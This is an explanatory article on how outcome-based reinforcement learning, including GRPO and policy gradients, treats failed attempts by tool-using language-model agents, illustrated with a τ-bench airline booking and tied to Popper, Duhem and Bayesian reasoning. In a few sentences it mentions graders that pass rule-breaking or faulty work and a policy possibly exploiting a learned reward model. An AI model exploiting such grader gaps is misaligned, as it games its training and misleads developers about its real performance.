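# How training on results shapes what agents learn from failed attempts

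## What is outcome-based feedback, and why do attempts fail?

Outcome-based feedback is a way of training an agent by having it try a task from start to finish, then giving it one score based only on the result. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and unrewarded behaviour less likely. Developers have used reinforcement learning to build game-playing programs and control robots. In the last few years, it has also become one of the main ways of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to solve problems and carry out tasks with software tools.

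Results are often easy to check. A short program can test whether a sum is right or a reservation exists without examining how the agent got there. But the result alone doesn't show which of the agent's choices deserve credit or blame, or how much was luck.

### One booking, one score

An airline might use an agent to book flights for its customers. The agent is a language model with a few online tools: `get_user_details`, `search_direct_flight` and `book_reservation`. A customer asks to fly from Seattle to New York on 20 May, in economy, with one suitcase. The agent calls tools, reads the results, exchanges messages with the customer and finally makes the booking.

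The example is modelled on a real test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a small airline with 300 flights between 20 US cities. The agent has a document of rules to follow, and a second language model plays the customer. The example's tool names come from a later version, which *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one the correct booking would have produced. It also checks that the agent told the customer every fact the task required. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is their product, so failing either check gives a score of 0.

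OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy gives each possible next action a probability, and the agent picks at random according to those probabilities, so two tries at the same booking can differ from the first message. An *attempt* is one try, from the customer's opening message to the final result; papers also call it a trajectory, an episode or a rollout. A *reward* is a number the agent receives for what happened at a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Our booking agent receives no reward until the end, so its return is the final 1 or 0.

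The *value* of a situation is the average return the agent can expect from that point under its current policy. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the value is the probability of success. Suppose the agent has found the right flight and now has to enter how many bags the customer will pay for. It can first work out the customer's free allowance from the airline's rules, or it can enter a number straight away, and its current policy does each half the time. If checking first leads to a correct booking in 80% of attempts and not checking does so in 40%, the value of the situation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

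The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the return to expect after that action and the value of the situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $V(s)$ the value, and $Q(s,a)$ the average return if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Checking the allowance has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and not checking has an advantage of −0.2. Training should make the agent check more often.

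These are averages, but each attempt yields only a 1 or a 0. With the numbers above, two in ten attempts where the agent checks the allowance still score 0, and four in ten where it does not check score 1.

### Scoring the result or scoring the steps

An *outcome reward* scores only the final result of an attempt. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) writes it as $R = r(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the last state. A *process reward* scores the individual steps, and the return is their sum, $R = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a mathematics problem, where an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also depends on whether the intermediate steps of the proof are correct.

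Now let the booking go wrong. The customer's membership includes a free suitcase, and the agent enters one paid bag. In τ-bench the booking tool would accept this, because Yao and colleagues left the baggage rules for the agent to apply. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a report on training models to use tools, gives a formula for each kind of reward. Its outcome reward is 1 if the attempt has the right format and the environment confirms that the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. Its step reward is 1 if a tool call matches the known correct call exactly, down to every parameter. Applied to the failed booking, they come out like this:

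| Tool call | Outcome reward | Process reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `get_user_details`: reads the right customer's profile | none yet | 1 |
| `search_direct_flight`: finds the right flight | none yet | 1 |
| `book_reservation`: right flight, but one paid bag where there should be none | 0 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward, this attempt gets the same reward as one in which the agent booked a flight to the wrong city or never called a tool. Under the process reward, it scores 2 out of 3, with the zero on the call that caused the failure. Process rewards require someone to know the right call at every step. *Klear-AgentForge* uses step rewards only on tasks with a single, known sequence of correct calls. Under exact matching, an agent would lose marks for also looking at one-stop flights, even when doing so is sensible.

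Training can also check each step of an attempt without rewarding steps separately. In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a travel-planning agent and deployed it in a business application of the ride-hailing company DiDi. Their *grader*, the part of the system that scores an attempt, first tests whether the itinerary is feasible as a whole. It then compares the itinerary, turn by turn, with the results of the flight, train and hotel searches. The agent receives a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 if any fails. When the grader finds an inconsistent turn, the reward therefore doesn't identify which turn it was.

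### Training on checkable results

Outcome-based training of language models is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and that model's scores serve as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a check, which in the simplest case is a function that returns 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls RLVR "the de facto method" wherever answers can be checked against the truth.

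Mathematics and code are the standard cases. For mathematics, the grader compares the final answer with the true one. For code, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that try the code on set inputs. The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, its training used one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model on the grounds that the model in training might exploit it.

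Developers then applied the same method to agents that use tools. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning is now a major way of training such agents, and many methods, including some for web browsing and online research, give one reward to the whole interaction. *RODS* (2026) formally defines this setup for tasks in which a user gives several instructions in turn. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 only after it responds to the last instruction, so an agent that handles four requests correctly but fails the fifth gets a zero for all five.

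The biggest change is in how much behaviour a single score has to cover. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts a typical answer to an easy mathematics problem at about 500 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Answers to hard competition problems can take more than 30,000. An agent's attempt takes from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely totals 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering set-up, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and each received a single score of 1 or 0.

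### Four ways to get a zero

OpenAI's primer gives the probability of an attempt $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ as a product:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting situation. Each $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks the action it picked, and each $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment responds as it did. Training can change only the $\pi$ terms. The grader scores the attempt after it ends, and that score may be wrong. A score of zero can therefore come from the policy, an unlucky draw from the policy, an unlucky draw from the environment, or the grader.

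A *poor choice*, the failure that training is meant to correct, happens when the policy makes a bad action likely. For example, an agent that nearly always enters a paid bag without checking the allowance will probably fail again if it repeats the same booking.

An *unlucky draw in the agent's own sampling* looks the same from outside. A policy that enters the right number of bags 95 times in 100 enters a wrong number the other five times. The action was bad, but the policy is mostly sound, and a second try would probably succeed. Yao and colleagues measured how much agents' results vary when they repeat the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of their online-shop tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. If the model could solve each task either always or never, the second figure would also have been 61%. If every try at every task had an independent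 61% chance of success, it would have been about 2%. The actual figure was between the two, because the model could both pass and fail many of the tasks.

Some of that variation came from the simulated customer, which is part of the environment from the agent's perspective. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench's database tools as deterministic and the customer's replies as random.

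Outside such a tidy simulation the tools misbehave as well, and this is where most *chance events in the environment* come from. The last seat sells between the search and the booking, or the booking service times out. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studies training under simulated tool faults of five types:

- an error that may vanish on a retry (45% of the mixture);
- a rate limit that blocks every call until a waiting time has passed (15%);
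- an outage in which one request fails for the rest of the attempt (10%);
- a stale read, which returns data from before the agent's latest change (15%);
- a list that arrives cut short (15%).

Developers have found such faults in their own training runs. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated training crashes. The developers first suspected the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. When they audited a sample of early attempts, they found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which the agent worked. These failures may not have caused every affected attempt to score zero, but in the worst cases one fault left the agent with empty responses for about 40 more steps. *ClawGym II* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which the software that reads the model's output sometimes cut off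 a correctly written tool call. The developers changed how the software does this, and they discard any attempt with an explicit sandbox failure before computing updates.

Bad luck and poor choices are not always easy to separate. If a retry would have cleared the error, an agent that gave up after one failed call is partly responsible for the failure; if the service was down for the whole attempt, it may not be. Developers treat tool faults in two opposite ways. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes protecting the agent from them with stored results, automatic retries and backup services, because unstable tools make it hard to tell whether the policy or the environment caused a poor result. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding faults on purpose, starting with mild ones and moving to harsher ones as the model copes. The resulting model did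 about as well or slightly better on standard tests, and much better in noisy conditions. Results look worse without that gradual build-up. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), agents tolerated a low rate of random tool failures during training, but at a rate of 10% they learned more slowly and did noticeably worse even on a fault-free test.

The last cause is *an error by the grader*, where the booking is right but the score is still 0. Yao and colleagues' program looks for required facts as exact text, so an agent that wrote a price out in words would fail even though it had informed the customer correctly. Tasks with more than one acceptable result can also produce wrong zeros. To limit these, Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until only one final database was possible, ran each shop task more than 40 times, and inspected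 the tasks with few or no successes. Graders also pass attempts that should fail. Unit tests often miss unusual inputs, as *TritonRL* (2025) points out, so faulty code can pass. In the airline tasks, an agent can break a rule and still score 1 if the final database is right. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses those tasks, has a language model judge whether the agent followed the airline's rules, but gives that judgement zero weight in the score.

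Each of the four calls for a different response. A bad habit needs correcting, whereas a rare slip needs only a small change to a policy that is already nearly right. After a tool fault, the agent may need to learn to retry, or may need no change at all. A grader's mistake calls for repairing the grader. But the training algorithm receives the same score of 0 in all four cases. *Luck Is Not Skill* needs 64 attempts per task to separate just the two kinds of chance, with eight attempts under each of eight fixed schedules of tool faults. Differences between schedules give an estimate of how much variation in the results comes from the environment, and differences within a schedule give an estimate of how much comes from the agent's sampling. An ordinary failed attempt is a single result, with no label for the schedule of tool faults behind it.

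Learning from a zero therefore requires finding which step was at fault. Zhang describes why a single score is poorly suited to this: it gives a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Working out who or what in the attempt was responsible is called *credit assignment*. Before that, however, one has to ask whether any step was at fault. If an outage or a grader's mistake produced the zero, there may be no faulty step, and dividing the blame more precisely does not help.

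## What can a single failed attempt show?

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what to conclude when a prediction fails, and a failed booking raises the same problem on a small scale. Their arguments provide a standard for judging training algorithms, which is what an ideal reasoner who knew the relevant probabilities and used them correctly would conclude from a score of zero.

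### Refuting and confirming

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it could in principle be refuted. He started from the logic of universal statements such as "all swans are white". No number of white swans proves this statement, because it covers indefinitely many cases, but one black swan contradicts it. This asymmetry between verifying and falsifying suggests that failures teach more than successes.

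What one failure or success can establish about an agent depends on the claim being tested. A single failure refutes "this plan always produces a correct booking". No number of failures can refute "this plan can produce a correct booking", though one success proves it. Most useful claims about an agent lie between these two, such as "this plan works 80% of the time". If that claim is true, ten failures in a row are very unlikely, with a probability of about one in ten million, but they don't contradict it.

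Popper accepted that, in strict logic, no finite series of observations contradicts a statement of probability, although in practice people will abandon one when the results go badly enough against it. He also wanted a reproducible effect, rather than a stray failure, before counting any theory as refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that falsification is simple in logic but not in practice, because an apparent counterexample may come from a biased observation or a measurement error.

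### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of their assumptions is false but not which one. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, combined with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that it travels more slowly. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, expected such a result to disprove the projectile theory, but Duhem argued that physicists determined to keep the theory could have changed one of the other assumptions instead.

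The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument from physics to knowledge in general. Philosophers now speak of the Duhem–Quine thesis, although Gillies treats the two men's claims as distinct. In a paper on how people protect their beliefs from contrary evidence, Gershman (2019) describes dividing blame among hypotheses as a credit assignment problem. Reinforcement learning uses the same term for dividing blame among actions.

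Expecting a booking to score 1 also means assuming that the plan is sound and that no slip, tool fault or grading error will spoil the result. If the booking scores 0, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Popper conceded that anyone can save a theory by adding an assumption made up for the purpose, so he proposed a rule of method that forbids doing so. But such assumptions can lead to discoveries, and Gershman gives Neptune as an example. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that the gravity of an unknown planet was responsible. They found Neptune in 1846.

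Proposing Neptune was respectable because astronomers could look for it. A developer can likewise reasonably blame an outage for a failed booking if someone can check the log. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defends Popper along these lines. It argues that supporting assumptions can be tested too, and that their record in those tests can help scientists decide what to give up.

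### The booking in numbers

Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule, have a different reply. They don't ask which assumption the failure refutes. They calculate how much less probable it makes each one. If $S$ means that the plan is sound and $F$ that the attempt failed, Bayes's theorem gives

$$P(S\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F\mid S)\,P(S)+P(F\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)}$$

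Suppose that before the attempt the probability that the booking agent's plan is sound is 0.7. This is the *prior*. A sound plan still fails 20% of the time, through slips, tool faults and grading errors, and an unsound one fails 90% of the time. After one failure the probability that the plan is sound is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.9\times0.3}=\frac{0.14}{0.41}\approx0.34$$

One failure is serious evidence against the plan, but there is still about one chance in three that nothing was wrong with the plan. A second, independent failure lowers that probability to about 0.10. If the first attempt had succeeded, the probability would have risen from 0.7 to about 0.95.

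Suppose the log shows that the booking service was down. Outages affect one attempt in ten, whatever the plan, and no booking can succeed during one. A sound plan and an unsound plan were then equally certain to fail, so the probability that the plan was sound stays at 0.7. If the log shows instead that the service was working, that probability falls to about 0.23, because excluding outages lowers a sound plan's chance of failing from 20% to one in nine, but an unsound plan's only from 90% to eight in nine. The original 0.34 is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each case produces a failure, and it is the best estimate available to a reasoner who sees only the zero.

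Both calculations depend on conditions that may not hold. An outage leaves the probability at 0.7 only if it is unrelated to the plan. If the agent planned to send fifty searches in a minute and the service blocked it, the block is evidence against the plan. The second failure has its full effect only if it is independent of the first. If both attempts ran during the same hour, any outage would have hit both. The second failure then adds little new evidence, and the two together lower the probability only to about 0.24.

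### Newton, the Moon and the tides

The best-known Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem concerns the Moon, whose motion was very slowly speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory predicted the effect, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction disagreed with observation. Astronomers still barely doubted Newton. Instead, they gave up the supporting assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, defended this reaction as rational, restating a calculation he had published in 1979.

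Let $T$ be the theory, $A$ the supporting assumption and $E$ the observation that conflicts with them. Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave $T$ a probability of 0.9 and $A$ a probability of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. If both are true, $E$ is impossible. If $A$ is true and $T$ false, $E$ has some very small probability $\varepsilon$, because hardly any rival to Newton's theory predicted the effect either. If $A$ is false, $E$ is 50 times as likely, at $50\varepsilon$, whether or not $T$ is true. Then

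$$P(E\mid T)=0.4\times50\varepsilon=20\varepsilon$$

$$P(E\mid \text{not }T)=0.6\times\varepsilon+0.4\times50\varepsilon=20.6\varepsilon$$

and the unknown $\varepsilon$ cancels out of the results:

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{0.9\times20}{0.9\times20+0.1\times20.6}=\frac{18}{20.06}\approx0.897$$

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{0.6\times0.1}{20.06}\approx0.003$$

The failed prediction lowers the probability of the theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and that of the supporting assumption from 0.6 to 0.003. This single observation shows that the two cannot both be true, and it counts almost entirely against the assumption.

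The usual objection is that the result depends entirely on the starting beliefs. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, points out that an astronomer who held the same beliefs with $T$ and $A$ exchanged would keep the assumption about tides and give up Newton's theory. For Mayo, the calculation shows what someone with certain beliefs would conclude, but not whether those beliefs were justified.

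That is true of the beliefs taken together but less true of the priors, as Dorling's variations show. He changed only the priors and kept the factor of 1/50, which measures how well the rival theories could account for the observation without giving up $A$. The first three rows of the table are his. The last two apply his formula to the case where every rival fully accounts for the observation, which makes the factor 1.

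| Prior of $T$ | Prior of $A$ | Factor for rivals | $T$ afterwards | $A$ afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When the factor is 1/50, most of the blame falls on the supporting assumption, even if it began as the more probable of the two, but when the factor is 1, most of the blame falls on whichever began as less probable. Dorling concluded that what matters most is how well the alternatives account for the same observation. This doesn't fully answer Mayo's objection, because the 1/50 is an estimate of what a nineteenth-century astronomer believed, but it does give the debate a more useful question. With an agent, one can sometimes settle the matter by trying a different plan under the same conditions. If that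 plan also fails, the first failure is only weak evidence against the first plan.

Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), objected that the standard solution begs the question against those who think Duhem's problem has no solution. His alternative uses just one consequence of the failed prediction, namely that $T$ and $A$ are not both true:

$$P(T\mid \text{not both})=P(T)\,\frac{1-P(A\mid T)}{1-P(T)\,P(A\mid T)}$$

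With Dorling's priors this gives 0.78 for Newton's theory, now a noticeable loss, and 0.13 for the assumption, the same as the fourth row of the table. When the two hypotheses are independent, the one with the higher prior always ends up more probable, so here the priors do decide. The approach suits a case where the reasoner knows only that something in the group was false, which is roughly the position of an algorithm that receives only a reward of zero. It ignores any further detail in the observation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two models, favors Dorling's.

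### Locating the error

Mayo argues that a failed prediction counts against a theory only if the evidence rules out an error in the supporting assumptions. This requires that the assumptions have passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed an error if there were one. No one had tested the assumption about tidal friction in this way, and Dorling's middling probability of 0.6 for it reflects that. The Moon's motion therefore gave no good reason to reject either Newton's theory or the assumption, and on Mayo's account a probability as low as 0.003 for the assumption goes far beyond the evidence. Astronomers needed separate evidence before they could blame the tides.

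Mayo's example of how to do this properly is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. One set of results disagreed with the prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror. Mayo writes that his confidence in Einstein did not persuade the other side and, if anything, made them more suspicious. The evidence that counted was an analysis of the data showing that the mirror was at fault.

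After the failed booking, the Bayesian lowers the probability that the plan is sound from 0.7 to 0.34. Mayo would say that the score of zero has not shown any fault in the plan while an outage or a grading error is still possible. She also objects that Bayesian inputs are opinions, but that objection is weaker here than in the history of astronomy, because developers can run sound and unsound plans hundreds of times and count the failures. If 70% of plans like this one are sound, then 34% of the failed first attempts will have had sound plans, regardless of anyone's opinion. The 0.34 figure is therefore a good basis for a bet, but it does not identify what went wrong, which a developer needs to know to make a repair. Mayo and the Bayesian would both want to see the log, because its contents would move the Bayesian's figure to 0.7 or 0.23 and give Mayo grounds to blame or clear the booking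 service.

Duhem doubted that physicists could often get this kind of evidence. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An agent's attempt is usually more like the watch, because developers can read every tool call, run the grader again and sometimes restart the attempt from the middle, which some methods of credit assignment depend on.

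### How much information a score carries

A failure can also teach little simply because everyone expected it. Information theory measures this in bits. The information in an outcome $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

$$h(x)=\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

so an unlikely outcome carries a lot of information and an expected one very little. If an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, each failure carries only about 0.014 bits, and each success about 6.6. At a success rate of 50%, either result carries one bit. Weighting each outcome by how often it happens gives the average information per attempt:

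| Success rate | Bits from a failure | Bits from a success | Average per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 12.5% | 0.19 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on choosing training tasks of suitable difficulty, proves that the average information per attempt is highest when the agent solves a task exactly 50% of the time. A task it solves once in eight tries yields slightly more than half as much information per attempt as one it solves four times in eight.

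Popper's asymmetry reverses on very hard tasks, where a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a sound plan succeeds only 2% of the time and an unsound one never does. A failure lowers the probability that the plan is sound from 0.7 to 0.696, while a single success raises it to 1. Failures are more informative when the agent rarely fails, because they are then unexpected.

Small amounts of information can add up, but only if the reasoner knows what each failure rules out. *Shannon Information Content of an Outcome* illustrates this with a game of finding a submarine hidden in one of 64 squares. A hit on the first shot gives 6 bits and a miss gives about 0.02. After 48 misses, the player has gained 2 bits, since only 16 squares remain, and a hit on the next shot gives the other 4. Unlike a miss in this game, which rules out a known square, a reward of zero at the end of a long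 attempt doesn't rule out any particular step as the cause of the failure. Even after a hundred such attempts, the agent may have nearly as many steps to suspect as before.

These quantities are tiny compared with those in *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. An attempt of 100,000 tokens with a pass/fail score provides at most one bit on average for the whole attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes the same comparison but calls it naive. A bit about whether a plan works may well be more useful to an agent than a bit about the next word of a web page.

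Low success rates make the shortage worse. In *bits per sample*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel assumes that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An agent that starts with a very low success rate would then spend most of its training at rates so low that failures carry almost no information.

Even these figures overstate how much a score can teach us about the agent's choices, because the score also depends on luck. In the booking example, where 41% of attempts fail, the score carries about 0.98 bits of information on average, but only about 0.33 of those bits are about whether the plan is sound. The rest come from slips, outages, grading errors and bad plans that occasionally succeed by luck. Checking each log for outages raises the 0.33 to about 0.38.

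## How does a training algorithm turn a failed attempt into an update?

The algorithms that train language models turn the score into one number for the whole attempt, then use it to make every action in the attempt slightly more or less likely. They keep no probability that the plan was sound, which an ideal reasoner would revise after a failed booking. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the cycle in which the policy generates answers, the grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy before the next round.

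### The policy gradient

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. Training looks for a change in the weights that raises the average score over all the attempts the policy might make:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the score of attempt $\tau$, and $P(\tau\mid\theta)$ is its probability under the current weights. The *gradient*, $\nabla J$, is the direction of change that raises the average fastest. Nobody can add up every possible attempt, but a rule from calculus, $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$, turns the gradient into an average that the algorithm can estimate by running some attempts:

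$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P(\tau\mid\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P(\tau\mid\theta)\big]$$

The probability of an attempt is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of separate terms. OpenAI's *Part 3*, from the same primer that supplied the definitions, points out that the environment's terms have a gradient of zero, which leaves only the policy's choices:

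$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The algorithm therefore doesn't need a model of how often seats sell out or services fail. Those events still affect training through $R(\tau)$, because an outage that lowers the reward from 1 to 0 changes the multiplier on every action in the attempt.

In practice the algorithm first subtracts a *baseline* $b$, roughly the score it would have expected, and moves the weights by

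$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. An attempt that scores above the baseline makes all its actions more likely, and one that scores below makes them all less likely.

### What the baseline does

Without a baseline, the algorithm multiplies a failed attempt's contribution to the update by its score of 0, so the policy learns directly only from successes. Failures become rarer only because probabilities add up to 1, so making successful actions more likely leaves less probability for the rest.

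Subtracting a baseline lets failures count without changing the update expected on average. In any situation, the average contribution of the baseline over the actions the policy might take is

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The proof works for any baseline that does not depend on the action the agent happened to take.

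The choice between checking the baggage allowance and guessing shows why a baseline is still useful. Checking succeeded 80% of the time and guessing 40%, and the value was 0.6. Suppose that a single weight, the log-odds of checking, controls this choice. Since the agent checks half the time, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is +0.5 for checking and −0.5 for guessing.

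| What happened | How often | Push towards checking, no baseline | Push towards checking, baseline 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked, scored 1 | 40% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Checked, scored 0 | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Guessed, scored 1 | 20% | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Guessed, scored 0 | 30% | 0 | +0.3 |
| Average | | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With the baseline, the average update is the same, but the variance of individual updates falls from 0.14 to 0.05, so the algorithm needs only about a third as many attempts to estimate the average equally precisely. If the agent checks and fails anyway, the update from that attempt still makes checking less likely, even though checking is the better choice. The updates reliably make checking more likely only when averaged over many attempts.

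### Comparing attempts at the same task

The natural baseline is the value of the situation, which the algorithm has to estimate somehow. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used older algorithm, trains a second network to do it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops that network. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and the group's average score becomes the baseline. In the form given by *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ receives the advantage

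$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_j r_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1G\sum_j(r_j-\mu)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the agent tries the Seattle booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two successes and six failures balance exactly. Other results give other numbers:

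| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An identical failed booking thus gets a penalty seven times as large when the other seven attempts succeed as when only one of them does. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes what this does over a whole training run. As the model improves, most advantages shrink towards zero, while a dwindling number of failures carry larger and larger penalties. (Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each task counts relative to the others.)

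The group mean includes the attempt's own score, which technically breaks the condition in the proof, but the effect is mild. In a group of eight, subtracting the group mean gives exactly seven-eighths of what subtracting the mean of the other seven would give. A related method, RLOO, leaves out the attempt's own score, according to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's book.

GRPO then gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, write the quantity it maximises as

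$$\mathbb{E}\;\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Before the weights change, every $\rho$ is 1, and the gradient is the policy gradient with $\hat A_i$ as the multiplier, averaged over the answer's length. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. If $c$ is 0.2, a token from a failed answer that has already lost a fifth of its probability gets no further push downwards from that batch.

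With scores of 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never score above the group mean. With graded scores it can, as *CoRPO* (2025) points out. If three failed attempts score −0.9 and a fourth scores −0.5, the mean is −0.8, and GRPO makes the fourth more likely. This is common early in training and on hard tasks, when most attempts fail.

If all eight attempts score 0, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the scores produce no update. The ideal reasoner would be almost certain after eight independent failures that the plan was unsound, but under GRPO they have the same effect as eight successes, which also produce no update. Such groups are common. If a policy solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success. Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 attempts per problem. Early in training, nearly 45% of the groups contained only failures,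 and by the end about 35% still did.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the weights can change even when every advantage is zero, because many versions of GRPO include a separate penalty, the KL term, for drifting from a fixed reference model. This change is unrelated to whether the attempts succeeded.

### Where the lost probability goes

When an update makes one token less likely, others must become more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out which ones. A language model gives every possible next token $v$ a number $z_v$, its *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities $\pi_v$ that add up to 1. If the model wrote token $y$ in a failed answer, the update changes the logits in the direction

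$$\Delta z_y\propto-\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v\propto+\pi_v\,\pi_y\quad\text{for every other token }v$$

Zhu and colleagues differentiate a token's probability, while the policy gradient uses the derivative of its logarithm. Taking the logarithm removes the shared factor $\pi_y$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In both versions, the more likely another token already was, the more it gains.

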